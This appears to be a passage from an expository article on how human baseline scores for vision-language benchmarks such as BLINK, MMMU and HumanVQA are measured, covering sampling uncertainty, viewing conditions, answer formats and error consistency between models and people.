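$$A + \frac{1-A}{2} = \frac{1+A}{2}$$

With 80% agreement, the human score can't exceed 90%, however good the labels are.

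Human scores also vary between the two halves of the benchmark. On the reflectance task, which asks which of two points has the darker surface, people scored 95.14% on the test items (13 mistakes in 268 answers) and 99.63% on the development items (one mistake). Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so either the test half has more doubtful items or a different pair of authors answered it.

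For the IQ test, two authors instead answered 100 sampled puzzles, 50 each, and scored 80% overall. Because they answered different puzzles, their agreement can't be measured. Fu and colleagues warn in a footnote that this score may not reflect typical human performance, which is probably why they left it out of the 95.70% average.

They also write that people can solve most of the tasks within seconds, but they mention no time limit or response times when describing the human test. As far as the description goes, the people whose accuracy was measured could look for as long as they liked.

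### Ninety students on MMMU

Yue and colleagues tested far more people. They recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each of MMMU's 30 subjects, and gave each student the 30 validation questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not search the internet, and they had to write out how they solved each problem, which discouraged guessing.

The humans took an open-book exam in the subject they were specialising in. A pharmacy student answered only pharmacy questions, whereas a model has to answer questions on pharmacy, music and mechanical engineering. The human score is therefore that of a panel of specialists, and any one student would do much worse on all 900 questions. The models could not consult textbooks, although their training data probably included many.

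Yue and colleagues report human scores of 76.2% for the worst expert, 82.6% for the middle one and 88.6% for the best. Their appendix breaks these down by discipline.

| Discipline | Questions | Worst (%) | Middle (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 120 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| Business | 150 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Science | 150 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| Health and medicine | 150 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
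| Humanities and social science | 120 | 74.2 | 85.0 | 89.2 |
| Technology and engineering | 210 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 86.2 |
| All | 900 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 |

Weighting each discipline by its number of questions reproduces the scores in the bottom row, which correspond to about 686, 743 and 797 correct answers out of 900. Each total must combine the answers of 30 students, because no student took more than one subject.

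The paper's main text does not explain how the students were sorted into worst, middle and best, but the later paper on MMMU-Pro lists the three human scores for each subject, on the 577 validation questions left after filtering. In 27 of the 30 subjects, the low scorer did no better than the middle one, who did no better than the high one. This would be very unlikely unless the students had been ranked within each subject. The 88.6% that Yue and colleagues attribute to "the best human expert" is therefore most likely the combined score of the top student in each subject, not the score of one person.

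### An estimated score on MMMU-Pro

For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues judged a new human test too slow and too expensive, so they estimated the human score from the students' original answers to the 577 shared questions. They kept the result, right or wrong, when a student had written out a solution. They treated the other answers as guesses and calculated how many would still be correct with ten options instead of four.

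The middle scorers gave 532 answers with a solution, of which 462 were right, and 45 without one, of which 12 were right. That is 474 correct answers out of 577, or 82.1%, on the original options. The estimate treats the 12 correct answers without a solution as lucky and replaces them with about four, which gives 466 correct answers, or 80.8%. The estimates for the low and high scorers are 73.0% and 85.4%.

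The formula for the guesses multiplies the number of answers without a solution by their share of all answers, which has no clear connection with the number of options. For the middle scorers, this gives $45 \times 45/577$, or about 3.5, while guessing among ten options would give 4.5, so the choice of formula makes little difference. The published counts for the low scorers can't all be right, because they add up to 625 answers to 577 questions.

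The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that six more options would not affect a student who had worked out the answer. This is plausible for a student who calculates a diameter correctly and looks for it in the list, but a student who makes a mistake is more likely to find their wrong result among ten options than among four. Yue and colleagues also assume that people do equally well when the question appears inside a photograph or screenshot, which seems a safer assumption.

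These assumptions affect the size of the gap between people and models. On MMMU's validation set, GPT-4o scored 13.5 points below the middle students. After the text-only filter, the gap was 17.4 points with four options and 26.8 with ten. The students' real answers support the 17.4-point gap, although they cover only a third of the questions. The additional 9.4 points depend on the assumption that people's scores barely fall when the number of options rises from four to ten.

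### Tests on a subset of the questions

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested people on MULTI-ELITE, a hard subset of their benchmark *MULTI*. The full benchmark has more than 18,000 questions from Chinese school exams, university exams, driving tests and civil-service aptitude tests, and about 41% of them include an image. MULTI-ELITE has 500 questions that annotators rated as difficult. In choosing them, Zhu and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4V had answered poorly.

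Seven people from leading Chinese universities answered these 500 questions and another 500 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Two of them answered each question, assigned by the subjects they had taken in the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. They could use textbooks and background notes that Zhu and colleagues had prepared for the benchmark, but not the internet. Zhu and colleagues call them experts, but here the word means strong students who had once taken an exam in the subject.

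People scored 86.1% on MULTI and 73.1% on MULTI-ELITE. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 76.9% and 53.1%, so the gap was 9 points on MULTI and 20 on MULTI-ELITE. People took both sets of questions, so the 20-point gap was measured, unlike the gap on MMMU-Pro. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the MULTI-ELITE questions partly because an earlier model had failed them.

Yang and colleagues tested people on 400 of the more than 5,000 questions in VSI-Bench, the benchmark built from 3D scans of rooms. They drew 50 questions at random from each of the eight tasks, and people averaged 79%. They also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 400 questions, which helps check whether the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. If a model scores three points higher on the subset than on the full benchmark, people would probably have scored somewhat lower on all the questions too.

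| Benchmark | People | Questions | People per question | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, 13 tasks | Two authors per task | All test items | 2 | 95.70 |
| BLINK, IQ test | Two authors | 100 sampled | 1 | 80 |
| MMMU | 90 final-year students | 900 (validation set) | 3 | 76.2, 82.6, 88.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Nobody new | 577 (from MMMU's records) | 3 | 73.0, 80.8, 85.4 (estimated) |
| MULTI | Seven experts | 500 sampled | 2 | 86.1 |
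| MULTI-ELITE | The same seven | All 500 | 2 | 73.1 |

### How precise a human score is

Suppose that people answer $n$ questions, drawn at random from a much larger set, and get a share $p$ of them right. The usual 95% interval for their score on the full set is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 100 questions, as on BLINK's IQ test, has a standard error of 0.04 and an interval of about ±8 points, from 72% to 88%. The interval is ±3 points for a score of 86.1% on 500 questions, roughly MULTI's case, and ±6 points for a score of 95% on 50 questions, the number in each VSI-Bench task.

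The formula doesn't work for perfect scores. People got all 132 of BLINK's forensics items right, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. A common rule of thumb is that no mistakes in $n$ answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about $3/n$, which is 2.3% here.

Having two people answer the same questions doesn't double the effective sample size, because some questions are hard for everyone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two people's results on the same question, the confidence interval for their average score is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as wide as one person's. On BLINK's functional correspondence task, one person's interval would be ±6.8 points. With two people, it would be ±4.8 if their mistakes were unrelated and still ±6.8 if they always missed the same questions.

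All of these intervals answer the question of how the score might change if the same people had received different questions. They don't cover what would happen if different people had taken the test. For that, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of ability in the group that the score is supposed to describe, and let $k$ be the number of people tested. A slightly cautious formula for the standard error of their average score is

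$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 8 points, which is a guess, and people average 80%. The table shows the resulting intervals, again using 1.96 standard errors.

| People tested | Questions | Interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | ±14 |
| 2 | 1,000 | ±11 |
| 20 | 100 | ±9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | ±4 |

With two people, asking ten times as many questions hardly reduces the uncertainty in the human score, because most of it comes from who the two people were. The formula also assumes that the researchers picked them at random from the group. Two people who created the benchmark are not a random sample of any wider group, so no interval can show how far their score is from that of people in general.

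### Three equally able students

Chance alone could produce the 12.4-point gap between the worst and best of MMMU's three human scores, so the gap may not show how much students differ.

Suppose that the three students in a subject are equally able, and that each has an 82.6% chance of getting any question right. On 30 questions, the standard deviation of one student's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.826 \times 0.174}{30}} \approx 0.069$$

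or 6.9 points. In a group of three, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. That is 5.9 points each way. If researchers rank the three students in every subject and then combine the top scorers, the best students will seem to be 5.9 points above average even though all of them are equally good.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes this effect smaller. If every student knows the answer to a question, chance doesn't affect their scores on it. Suppose all three students are certain to answer two thirds of the questions correctly and have a 48% chance on each of the rest. Their average is still 82.6%, but the standard deviation falls to 5.3 points and the highest score is only about 4.5 points above average.

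| | Worst (%) | Middle (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal students, all questions equally hard | 76.7 | 82.6 | 88.5 |
| Equal students, one third of the questions hard | 78.1 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| MMMU's students | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 |

The spread of MMMU's student scores is very close to the first row, but that doesn't prove that the students were equally able. Their questions certainly varied in difficulty, so chance explains less of the spread than the first row suggests, and real differences between students explain the rest. The implied standard deviation of ability within a subject is about 2 points under the first row's assumptions and 5 points under the second's. Each student's answers to each question would resolve this, because they show which questions everyone got right.

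If the top students took a second set of 30 questions, their combined score would probably be lower than 88.6%, since part of their lead was luck. The weakest students would probably improve for the same reason. Comparing the 88.6% with one run of a model is therefore misleading, because picking the best of three runs in each subject would raise the model's score in much the same way. The average of the three students, 82.5%, is the fairer comparison.

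### Which human the score describes

Writers use "human performance" for at least four different quantities, and the same set of answers can give a different number for each.

The average person is the hardest of these to measure because it requires a sample that represents some population, and none of the benchmarks in the table above has one. McCaslin and colleagues cite a related problem in reports on new models, where developers claim scores "above human average" without defining whom they averaged. BLINK's human score of 95.70% is the average of its own authors' scores.

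An expert score depends on who counts as an expert. MMMU's experts were students close to finishing a degree in the subject, and MULTI's had taken it in an entrance exam. A practising pharmacist might do better than a pharmacy student on clinical questions and worse on textbook chemistry. Yue and colleagues designed MMMU around a definition that puts an expert-level AI at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. On average, the best of three people picked at random is at the 75th percentile of their group, and the best of nine is at the 90th. Even if chance played no part in their scores, MMMU's top students would on average be well below the 90th percentile of final-year students, let alone of professionals.

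The best individual's score also rises with the number of people tested. With ten equally able students per subject instead of three, the top score on MMMU would be about ten points above the average instead of six. A model could then fall below "the best human" only because the researchers had recruited more people.

A group's majority answer can be more accurate than any of its members. If three students each have an 82.6% chance on every question and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them are right 92% of the time, which is higher than the expected score of the best student. But if they all know the same two thirds of the answers and have a 48% chance on each of the rest, the majority is right only 82.2% of the time, slightly less often than the average student. Voting helps only when people fail on different questions and are right more often than not on the hard ones. *HumanVQA*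 uses the majority answer of four to nine people to compare which items people and models get wrong, but average accuracy to compare their scores.

A model that scored 84% on MMMU would be above the average student, below the top students in each subject, and above or below a majority vote depending on how the students' mistakes overlap. Readers can't tell from a headline like "model passes human experts" which of these comparisons was used.

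### Human scores as proof that a task can be solved

Many benchmark authors would say they never meant to measure human ability precisely. *HumanVQA* makes this point for MMVP, Winoground and V\*. Its controlled tests produced a human score close to the published one for Winoground, but well below the published ones for MMVP and V\*. The paper says this doesn't diminish the earlier work, because the published scores were intended only to show that the tasks were solvable.

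When the human score is meant to show that someone can apply a benchmark's conventions, a small group of well-informed people is a sensible choice. The group can include the benchmark's authors, even though they know the conventions better than other people, and it can use textbooks. The most relevant figure would be the share of items that at least one person answered correctly, which is higher than the average score. Authors who had already seen the labels would still be a problem, since they could reproduce a wrong label from memory.

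Many papers use the human score for more than this. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-4V scores 44.44 points below people on BLINK. Yue and colleagues take the best students' 88.6% as evidence of a gap between human expertise and current models, and Zhu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from MULTI. These claims were safe at the time because the gaps were so large. On BLINK, even a 14-point error in the human score would have left GPT-4V 30 points behind.

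The margin is now much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.4% on BLINK's validation items, about eight points below the authors' 95.67% on the same items. People unfamiliar with the benchmark might well score several points lower than its authors, but nobody has published a score for them on the full set. BLINK's human test was precise enough to show that GPT-4V was far behind people in 2024, but not to show how close the best models have come since.

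## How viewing conditions change the human score

The human test for BLINK had no stated time limit, although Fu and colleagues claim that people can solve most of its tasks "within a blink". What people notice in a photograph depends on how long they look and whether they know what to look for. *HumanVQA* measured both effects on items from existing benchmarks.

### The HumanVQA experiment

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmark subsets, 960 in total. Some of these benchmarks test whether a caption fits a picture. Others, such as V\* and MME-RealWorld, ask about small details in large images. The items had two to five options, so the researchers kept each item's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong option. This made chance level 50% on every benchmark.

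Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or until they pressed a key. Eighty milliseconds is long enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short to move the eyes. A patch of visual noise followed the image, and then the question appeared. In half of the blocks, participants also read the question before they saw the image. The two exposure times and two question orders gave four viewing conditions.

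The study had 153 participants. One hundred did the main experiment online, 20 did it in a laboratory with a chin rest and a webcam that recorded their gaze, and 33 took a separate online test with the original answer options. Together they completed 35,136 trials. Each person in the main experiment answered 240 items and saw each only once, so nobody could remember an image from an easier condition.

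Timed experiments are difficult to run in strangers' browsers. Online participants resized a box on the screen to match a credit card held against it, which let the software show images at a known width of 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches. The software also logged how long each image stayed on the screen, and the median for images meant to last 80 milliseconds was 83.9 milliseconds. The researchers kept only people who passed at least six of eight attention checks, and 84 of the 100 passed all eight.

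### Accuracy in the four conditions

The table gives the online participants' accuracy, corrected for guessing as in earlier sections. The last column shows how many of 20 models scored higher than people on the same items.

| Condition | Exposure | Question before the image | Human accuracy (%) | Corrected (%) | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9 | 34 | 13 |
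| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7 | 37 | 13 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8 | 52 | 7 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0 | 62 | 6 |

People scored 14 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse (95% interval 12.5 to 15.6). After correction for guessing, the share of items they could answer nearly doubled.

Unlimited viewing time alone raised people's scores by 8.8 points. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points when people had unlimited time, but only 1.8 when they had 80 milliseconds. Someone who knows the question is about the colour of a clock can look for the clock, but only if there is time to move their eyes. Memory probably also accounts for some of the 5.2 points, because people who hadn't read the question first had to remember the whole picture.

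People were most accurate under guided search on all ten benchmarks. The difference in accuracy between guided search and the glimpse ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. It could be much larger on single items. All five people who saw one Winoground item under guided search got it right, compared with one of the six who only glimpsed it.

Other details of the display mattered less. Accuracy was 71.7% for the smallest images and 74.4% for the largest, and the length of the visual noise made no detectable difference.

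Even with unlimited time, people looked for a median of only 1.8 to 2.7 seconds. They earned $14 an hour, and the researchers rejected sessions longer than 140 minutes, so participants had some reason to work quickly. So the 81.0% is the accuracy of paid online workers who usually looked for two or three seconds, and more patient people might do better.

These results show that people may fail a question after a glimpse even if they find it easy with more time to look. They don't test Fu and colleagues' claim directly, because none of the 960 items come from BLINK. Showing that a benchmark's tasks take people only a moment requires a human test with a time limit.

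### Which models score above people

Thirteen of the 20 models outscored people who glimpsed the image, and six of those also outscored people under guided search. The six were Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The other seven scored above or below humans depending on the viewing condition. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 72.4%, which is 5.5 points above the human score after a glimpse and 8.6 points below the one under guided search.

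The count for free viewing depends on a 0.1-point difference between InternVL2.5-1B, which scored 75.9%, and people, who scored 75.8%. That difference is too small to matter, because the margin of error on the human score alone is nearly two points.

The counts of 13 and 6 also depend on which models the researchers chose. Six of the 20 models are dual encoders, such as CLIP, which turn the image and each answer option into separate vectors and pick the option whose vector is closest to the image's. All six scored below people in every condition. The other 14 read the question and answer it in text, and 13 of them beat the human score in the glimpse condition. Most of these were small or at least a year old, so a set of the strongest current models would probably produce higher counts.

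### Published scores and guided search

Three of the ten benchmarks came with a single published human score that the researchers could compare with their own.

| Benchmark | Published score (%) | Glimpse (%) | Guided search (%) | Published minus guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5 | 66.5 | 87.5 | 2 |
| MMVP | 95.7 | 65.1 | 82.5 | 13 |
| V\* | 98.95 | 48.0 | 60.6 | 38 |

The comparison is rough because the published scores cover the full benchmarks in their original format, while HumanVQA used 96 items from each, and because the three benchmarks scored people in different ways. With 96 items, the choice of items could move a score near 60% by up to about ten points, which is too little to explain the 38-point difference on V\*.

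For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) wrote pairs of captions with the same words in a different order. For example, one caption might describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. Each pair comes with two images, one for each caption. Crowd workers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched, and at least ten people judged each combination. A pair counted as correct only if, for both images, more people accepted the right caption than the wrong one.

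HumanVQA instead asked one person at a time to choose between the two captions for one image. Someone who chooses correctly for 87.5% of images could get both images right in anywhere from 75% to 87.5% of pairs, depending on how often they get both images of a pair wrong. The two-point difference could therefore be as large as 14 points under the original scoring.

Thrush and colleagues thought their own figure was too low. All ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images of one pair, because nothing prompted them to compare it with the other caption. They expected people to score substantially higher if shown both images and both captions together. But combining ten people's judgements usually gives a better score than one person would get. The close match between 89.5% and 87.5% may come from several differences that cancel out.

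MMVP's human score of 95.7% is the average of four volunteers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the share of questions answered correctly, while HumanVQA treats it as the share of pairs in which both questions were answered correctly. People in the guided search condition answered 82.5% of single questions correctly, so the gap is 13 points if the 95.7% is a share of questions. If it is a share of pairs, the gap is between 13 and 31 points, because people who answer 82.5% of single questions correctly would get between 65% and 82.5% of the pairs right.

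V\* has the largest gap between its original human score and the score in HumanVQA. Wu and Xie (2023) built the benchmark from 191 photographs that average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels and asked about objects that are hard to find. The original human score of 98.95% would correspond to two mistakes in 191 answers. In HumanVQA, people scored about 50%, or chance level, in every condition except guided search, where they scored 60.6%. HumanVQA had also made many of the questions easier by removing two of the three wrong options.

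The HumanVQA participants scored 60.6% on V\*, most likely because they couldn't see the objects. The median browser window was 1,536 pixels wide, and the largest image size filled at most 62.5% of it, or 960 pixels. An object 20 pixels across in the original photograph would shrink to about 8 pixels on the screen, and participants couldn't zoom in. The researchers also suspect this and propose testing it by letting participants zoom. Until someone runs that test, the score shows how people did with a reduced copy of the image and is weak evidence of whether they can answer V\*'s questions.

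### Two options or the original options

Cutting every item to two options made the benchmarks easier to compare, but it also changed the test. To measure the effect, the researchers gave 33 new participants 192 items from the four benchmarks that originally had more than two options. These items kept their original options, four on average. The new participants scored 16 to 21 points lower than the main group had on the two-option versions of the same items.

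| Condition | Two options (%) | Original options (%) | Two options, corrected (%) | Original options, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2 | 41.1 | 18 | 21 |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3 | 41.5 | 25 | 22 |
| Free viewing | 67.2 | 51.0 | 34 | 35 |
| Guided search | 73.6 | 57.8 | 47 | 44 |

The corrected scores differ by at most three points between the formats, so nearly all of the drop comes from the fall in the chance of guessing right, from 50% to about 25%. The extra wrong options seem to have misled people very little.

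Viewing condition still affected scores after the answer options were changed. People scored 14.4 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse when they had two options, and 16.7 points higher when they had the original ones. After correction for guessing, the gap is larger with two options, at about 29 points against 22, so it isn't clear that the effect is larger in either format.

Some models lost more accuracy than people did when questions had their original options instead of two. Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.7% with two options, eight points above people under guided search, but 51.3% with the original options, more than six points below them. After correction for guessing, the model fell from 63% to 35%, while people fell from 47% to 44%. The additional wrong options apparently misled this model but not the participants. Of the 20 models, eight scored above people under guided search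 on these items with two options, and six did with the original options.

Here, giving people an easier format than the models would raise the human score by around 16 points or more. MMMU-Pro estimated how ten options would change the scores of students who had seen four, rather than running a new human test. The HumanVQA data give some support to the assumption that extra options rarely mislead people who know the answer. But HumanVQA's questions test perception, and people make different mistakes on those than on exam questions.

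### Small changes to the image on the model side

Models also respond to details of presentation that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's accuracy on three BLINK tasks changed with the colour and size of the circles that mark points in an image. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) later built larger test sets to study this, using two kinds of BLINK question, about which point is nearer and which points match across two images.

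The default marker was a small red circle with its label above. Sixteen variants changed the colour to blue, the circle to a square, the size of the marker or text, or the position of the label. Nine VLMs answered the same questions with each variant, and their accuracy changed by up to 21 points. Changes to the size and the label generally had larger effects than changes to the colour or shape, and no marker was best for every model.

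The clearest example is InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on BLINK's depth questions. Its scores are consistent with a set of 85 questions. It went from 65 correct answers and fourth place with the default marker to 54 and eighth place with square markers.

Feng and colleagues also report that larger label text lifted InternVL3-8B above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. But InternVL3-8B got only one more question right and Gemini got one fewer, so their order is almost no evidence of which is better at judging depth.

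The statistical evidence is mixed too. Feng and colleagues compared each variant with the default on the same items, so the choice of items can't explain the differences. They found that every model had at least one variant that differed significantly from the default. But with 16 variants and a 5% error rate, a model unaffected by markers would show at least one such difference 56% of the time if the tests were independent. The size of the largest changes is better evidence than the number of significant ones.

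Image compression had a similar effect. JPEG files discard some detail to save space, but people can hardly see the loss at quality settings above 70. Changing the setting reordered the models on BLINK's depth questions but caused only one change of order on MME, which mostly tests recognition and knowledge. Feng and colleagues think this is because judging depth requires finer visual detail. The small number of depth questions probably also contributes, since one or two different answers can change a model's rank.

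Some changes of format make little difference. Tong and colleagues swapped the order of the two answer options on MMVP, and GPT-4V's score went from 38.7% to 40.3%. When they replaced the letters (a) and (b) with numbers, it scored 37.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested the variants only on models, so the effect on people is unknown. A change from red to blue would probably make no difference to a person, but a label that covers part of an object, or a marker too small to find, could affect both people and models.

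### What equal conditions could mean

A fair comparison would test people and models under the same conditions, but they take in images differently. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they need time to move their eyes around a picture. They also forget what they saw. A model receives the whole image at once, as a fixed number of vectors called visual tokens. It can use them throughout its answer, but it can't recover detail lost when the image was converted to tokens.

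The number of visual tokens a model receives is roughly comparable to the size of the image on a person's screen. In HumanVQA, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell each time this number was reduced.

| Visual tokens | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy (%) | Difference from guided search (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 87.5 | +6.5 |
| 256 | 83.4 | +2.4 |
| 64 | 80.9 | −0.1 |
| 16 | 76.1 | −4.9 |

The same model scores above, level with or below people depending on the image resolution it is given, which a results table might not mention. People would presumably also be more accurate if they could see more detail. Comparing a model at full resolution with people who can't zoom favours the model on questions about small objects.

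Models can also look more than once. Wu and Xie built a system that searches an image for the object in the question. It divides the image into smaller and smaller pieces, starting with those most likely to contain the object. It scored 75.4% on V\*, compared with 45.0% for a similar model without the search. Like a person, the system needs time to search, and it took six seconds per object on average. On another set of photographs, it found its target in 2.8 steps on average, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for a search guided by recordings of human eye movements.

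Reasoning is harder to match between people and models. HumanVQA required models to reply with a single letter and capped replies at ten tokens for the GPT models and 50 for Gemini. This left no room for the long reasoning that many current models normally do before they answer. Participants could think for as long as they liked, both before and after they saw the image. Letting the models reason would probably raise some of their scores, particularly on questions that require several steps, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

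Telling a model to act like a person with limited time doesn't make the conditions equal either. The researchers asked 12 models to predict how someone would answer under a particular viewing condition, such as seeing the image for 80 milliseconds. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but accuracy varied by at most three points across the four conditions. Human accuracy varied by 14 points, so measuring how people do after a brief look still requires testing people.

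Equal conditions could mean that people and models get the same image at the same resolution, or that each gets whatever lets it do its best. Guided search on a fixed screen falls between the two, because a person reads the question first, as a model effectively does, but can't enlarge the picture. The fairest test of who can find a small object in a large photograph would let people zoom in and let models search. If the test is about what can be seen in a reduced copy, both should get the reduced copy.

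### The recommended protocol and its limits

The HumanVQA researchers recommend four practices for anyone who compares models with people:

- Use guided search as the standard human reference. It is the closest of the four conditions to how VLMs take a test, and people agree with each other most under it. They advise against treating it as the best that people can do.
- Give people and models the same items, answer options and scoring.
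- Let people zoom in or see the full resolution when a question depends on small details. Otherwise, describe the human score as limited by the display.
- Report the exposure time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, the number of people per item and how far they agreed.

Feng and colleagues recommend similar practices for models. They say benchmark designers should publish the clean images and the coordinates of the marked points, so that other researchers can draw the markers differently. Designers should also average scores over several marker styles, report confidence intervals, and treat models as tied when their intervals overlap substantially.

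Guided search on a fixed screen gives a more reproducible human score than a test taken by two of a benchmark's authors, but the HumanVQA data include only four to nine online answers per item in each condition. That is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of items, but not to judge a single item. If six people answer a question that half of the population would get right, the standard error of their score is about 20 percentage points.

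Most of the data come from questions with two options, and only 192 items have their original answer options. The study has no open-ended questions, so it can't show how people would do on a benchmark like MM-Vet. The online participants were adults who lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and used a computer. Children, older people with weaker eyesight and people reading in a second language might need to look for longer, and might score differently in all four conditions.

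## Do models and people fail on the same questions?

In *HumanVQA*, the small VLM InternVL2.5-1B was almost exactly as accurate as people in the free viewing condition. Their scores would be just as close if they had failed on completely different items.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions about small details and 50 about how objects relate to each other. A model gets all of the detail questions and 30 of the relation questions right, and a person does the reverse. Both score 80%, but the model is weak on relations and the person is weak on details.

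*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can combine local cues into a whole figure. On one of its 12 task families, the best VLM scored 88% and people averaged 71%, but on another, the best VLM scored 18% and people averaged 89%. The human figures are rough, since only seven people took the test and the percentages match 25 and 31 correct answers out of 35. Still, the 71-point gap on the second family is too large to be sampling error.

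Scores for each question type show such differences only if the designers' categories separate them, while comparing results item by item doesn't require categories.

### Error consistency

Error consistency is how far two answerers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies predict. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their accuracies. If their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is, on average,

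$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share actually observed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which statisticians developed to compare human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Kappa is 0 when two answerers' errors overlap as much as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. If each is right on 80% of items, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of items, chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$.

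The table gives other possible results for two answerers who each miss 20 of 100 items.

| Items that both miss | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 (expected by chance) | 68 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Raw agreement is misleading when accuracy is high. If a model and a person are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never miss the same one.

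Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret kappa when two answerers are equally accurate. If the second answerer copies the first one's result on some items and is right or wrong independently on the rest, kappa is the share of items copied, which is 37.5% in the example.

Guessing also lowers kappa. Suppose two test-takers know the answers to the same 60% of two-option items and flip a coin on the other 40%. Each scores 80%, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of items, so kappa is again 0.375 despite their identical knowledge. Even people with the same abilities would rarely reach a kappa of 1, so a model's kappa with people needs to be compared with the kappa between people.

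Differences in accuracy limit kappa too. A model that is right 93.5% of the time and a person who is right 81% of the time can agree on at most 87.5% of items, so their kappa can't exceed about 0.46. If one answerer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, kappa is always 0. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per answerer and accuracy of around 75%, never more than 90%.

### Earlier results from image classifiers

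*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare people with image classifiers. Its measure, kappa, is 0 when two observers' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts from their accuracies, and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 0.331 between people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

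A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and blurred photographs. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets. On 12 sets, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly.

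Klein and colleagues later reanalysed the 2021 data with confidence intervals. People were still more consistent with each other than models were with people, but most models could not be reliably distinguished from their neighbours in the ranking. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses newer distortions, reports kappa between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

On one task, some recent models agree with people as much as people agree with each other. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average kappa between two people, 0.489. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the human figure.

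Eighty images is a small sample for such a noisy measure, and kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Still, the results show that a model can be highly accurate and make human-like errors, and that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how human-like the errors are.

### Model and human errors in HumanVQA

*HumanVQA* compares each model's errors with human errors under four viewing conditions. For each item and condition, it uses the majority answer of four to nine online participants and counts ties as correct. The highest kappa between any model and a human majority was about 0.4, while kappa between one person and the majority of the others averaged 0.63 under guided search.

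The researchers then asked which condition's errors were most similar to each model's errors. They divided the number of items on which the model and the majority disagreed by the number expected if the model's errors were random. This ratio is approximately $1 - \kappa$, so a lower ratio means more similar errors.

SigLIP, for example, is a dual encoder, which encodes the image and the text separately. If its errors were random, it would disagree with the glimpse majority on about 430 of the 960 items. It disagreed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87, which was its lowest in any condition.

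| Viewing condition | Kappa, one person and the rest | Dual encoders closest to it | Other VLMs closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 0.37 | 5 | 2 |
| Cued glimpse | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Free viewing | 0.51 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided search | 0.63 | 0 | 8 |

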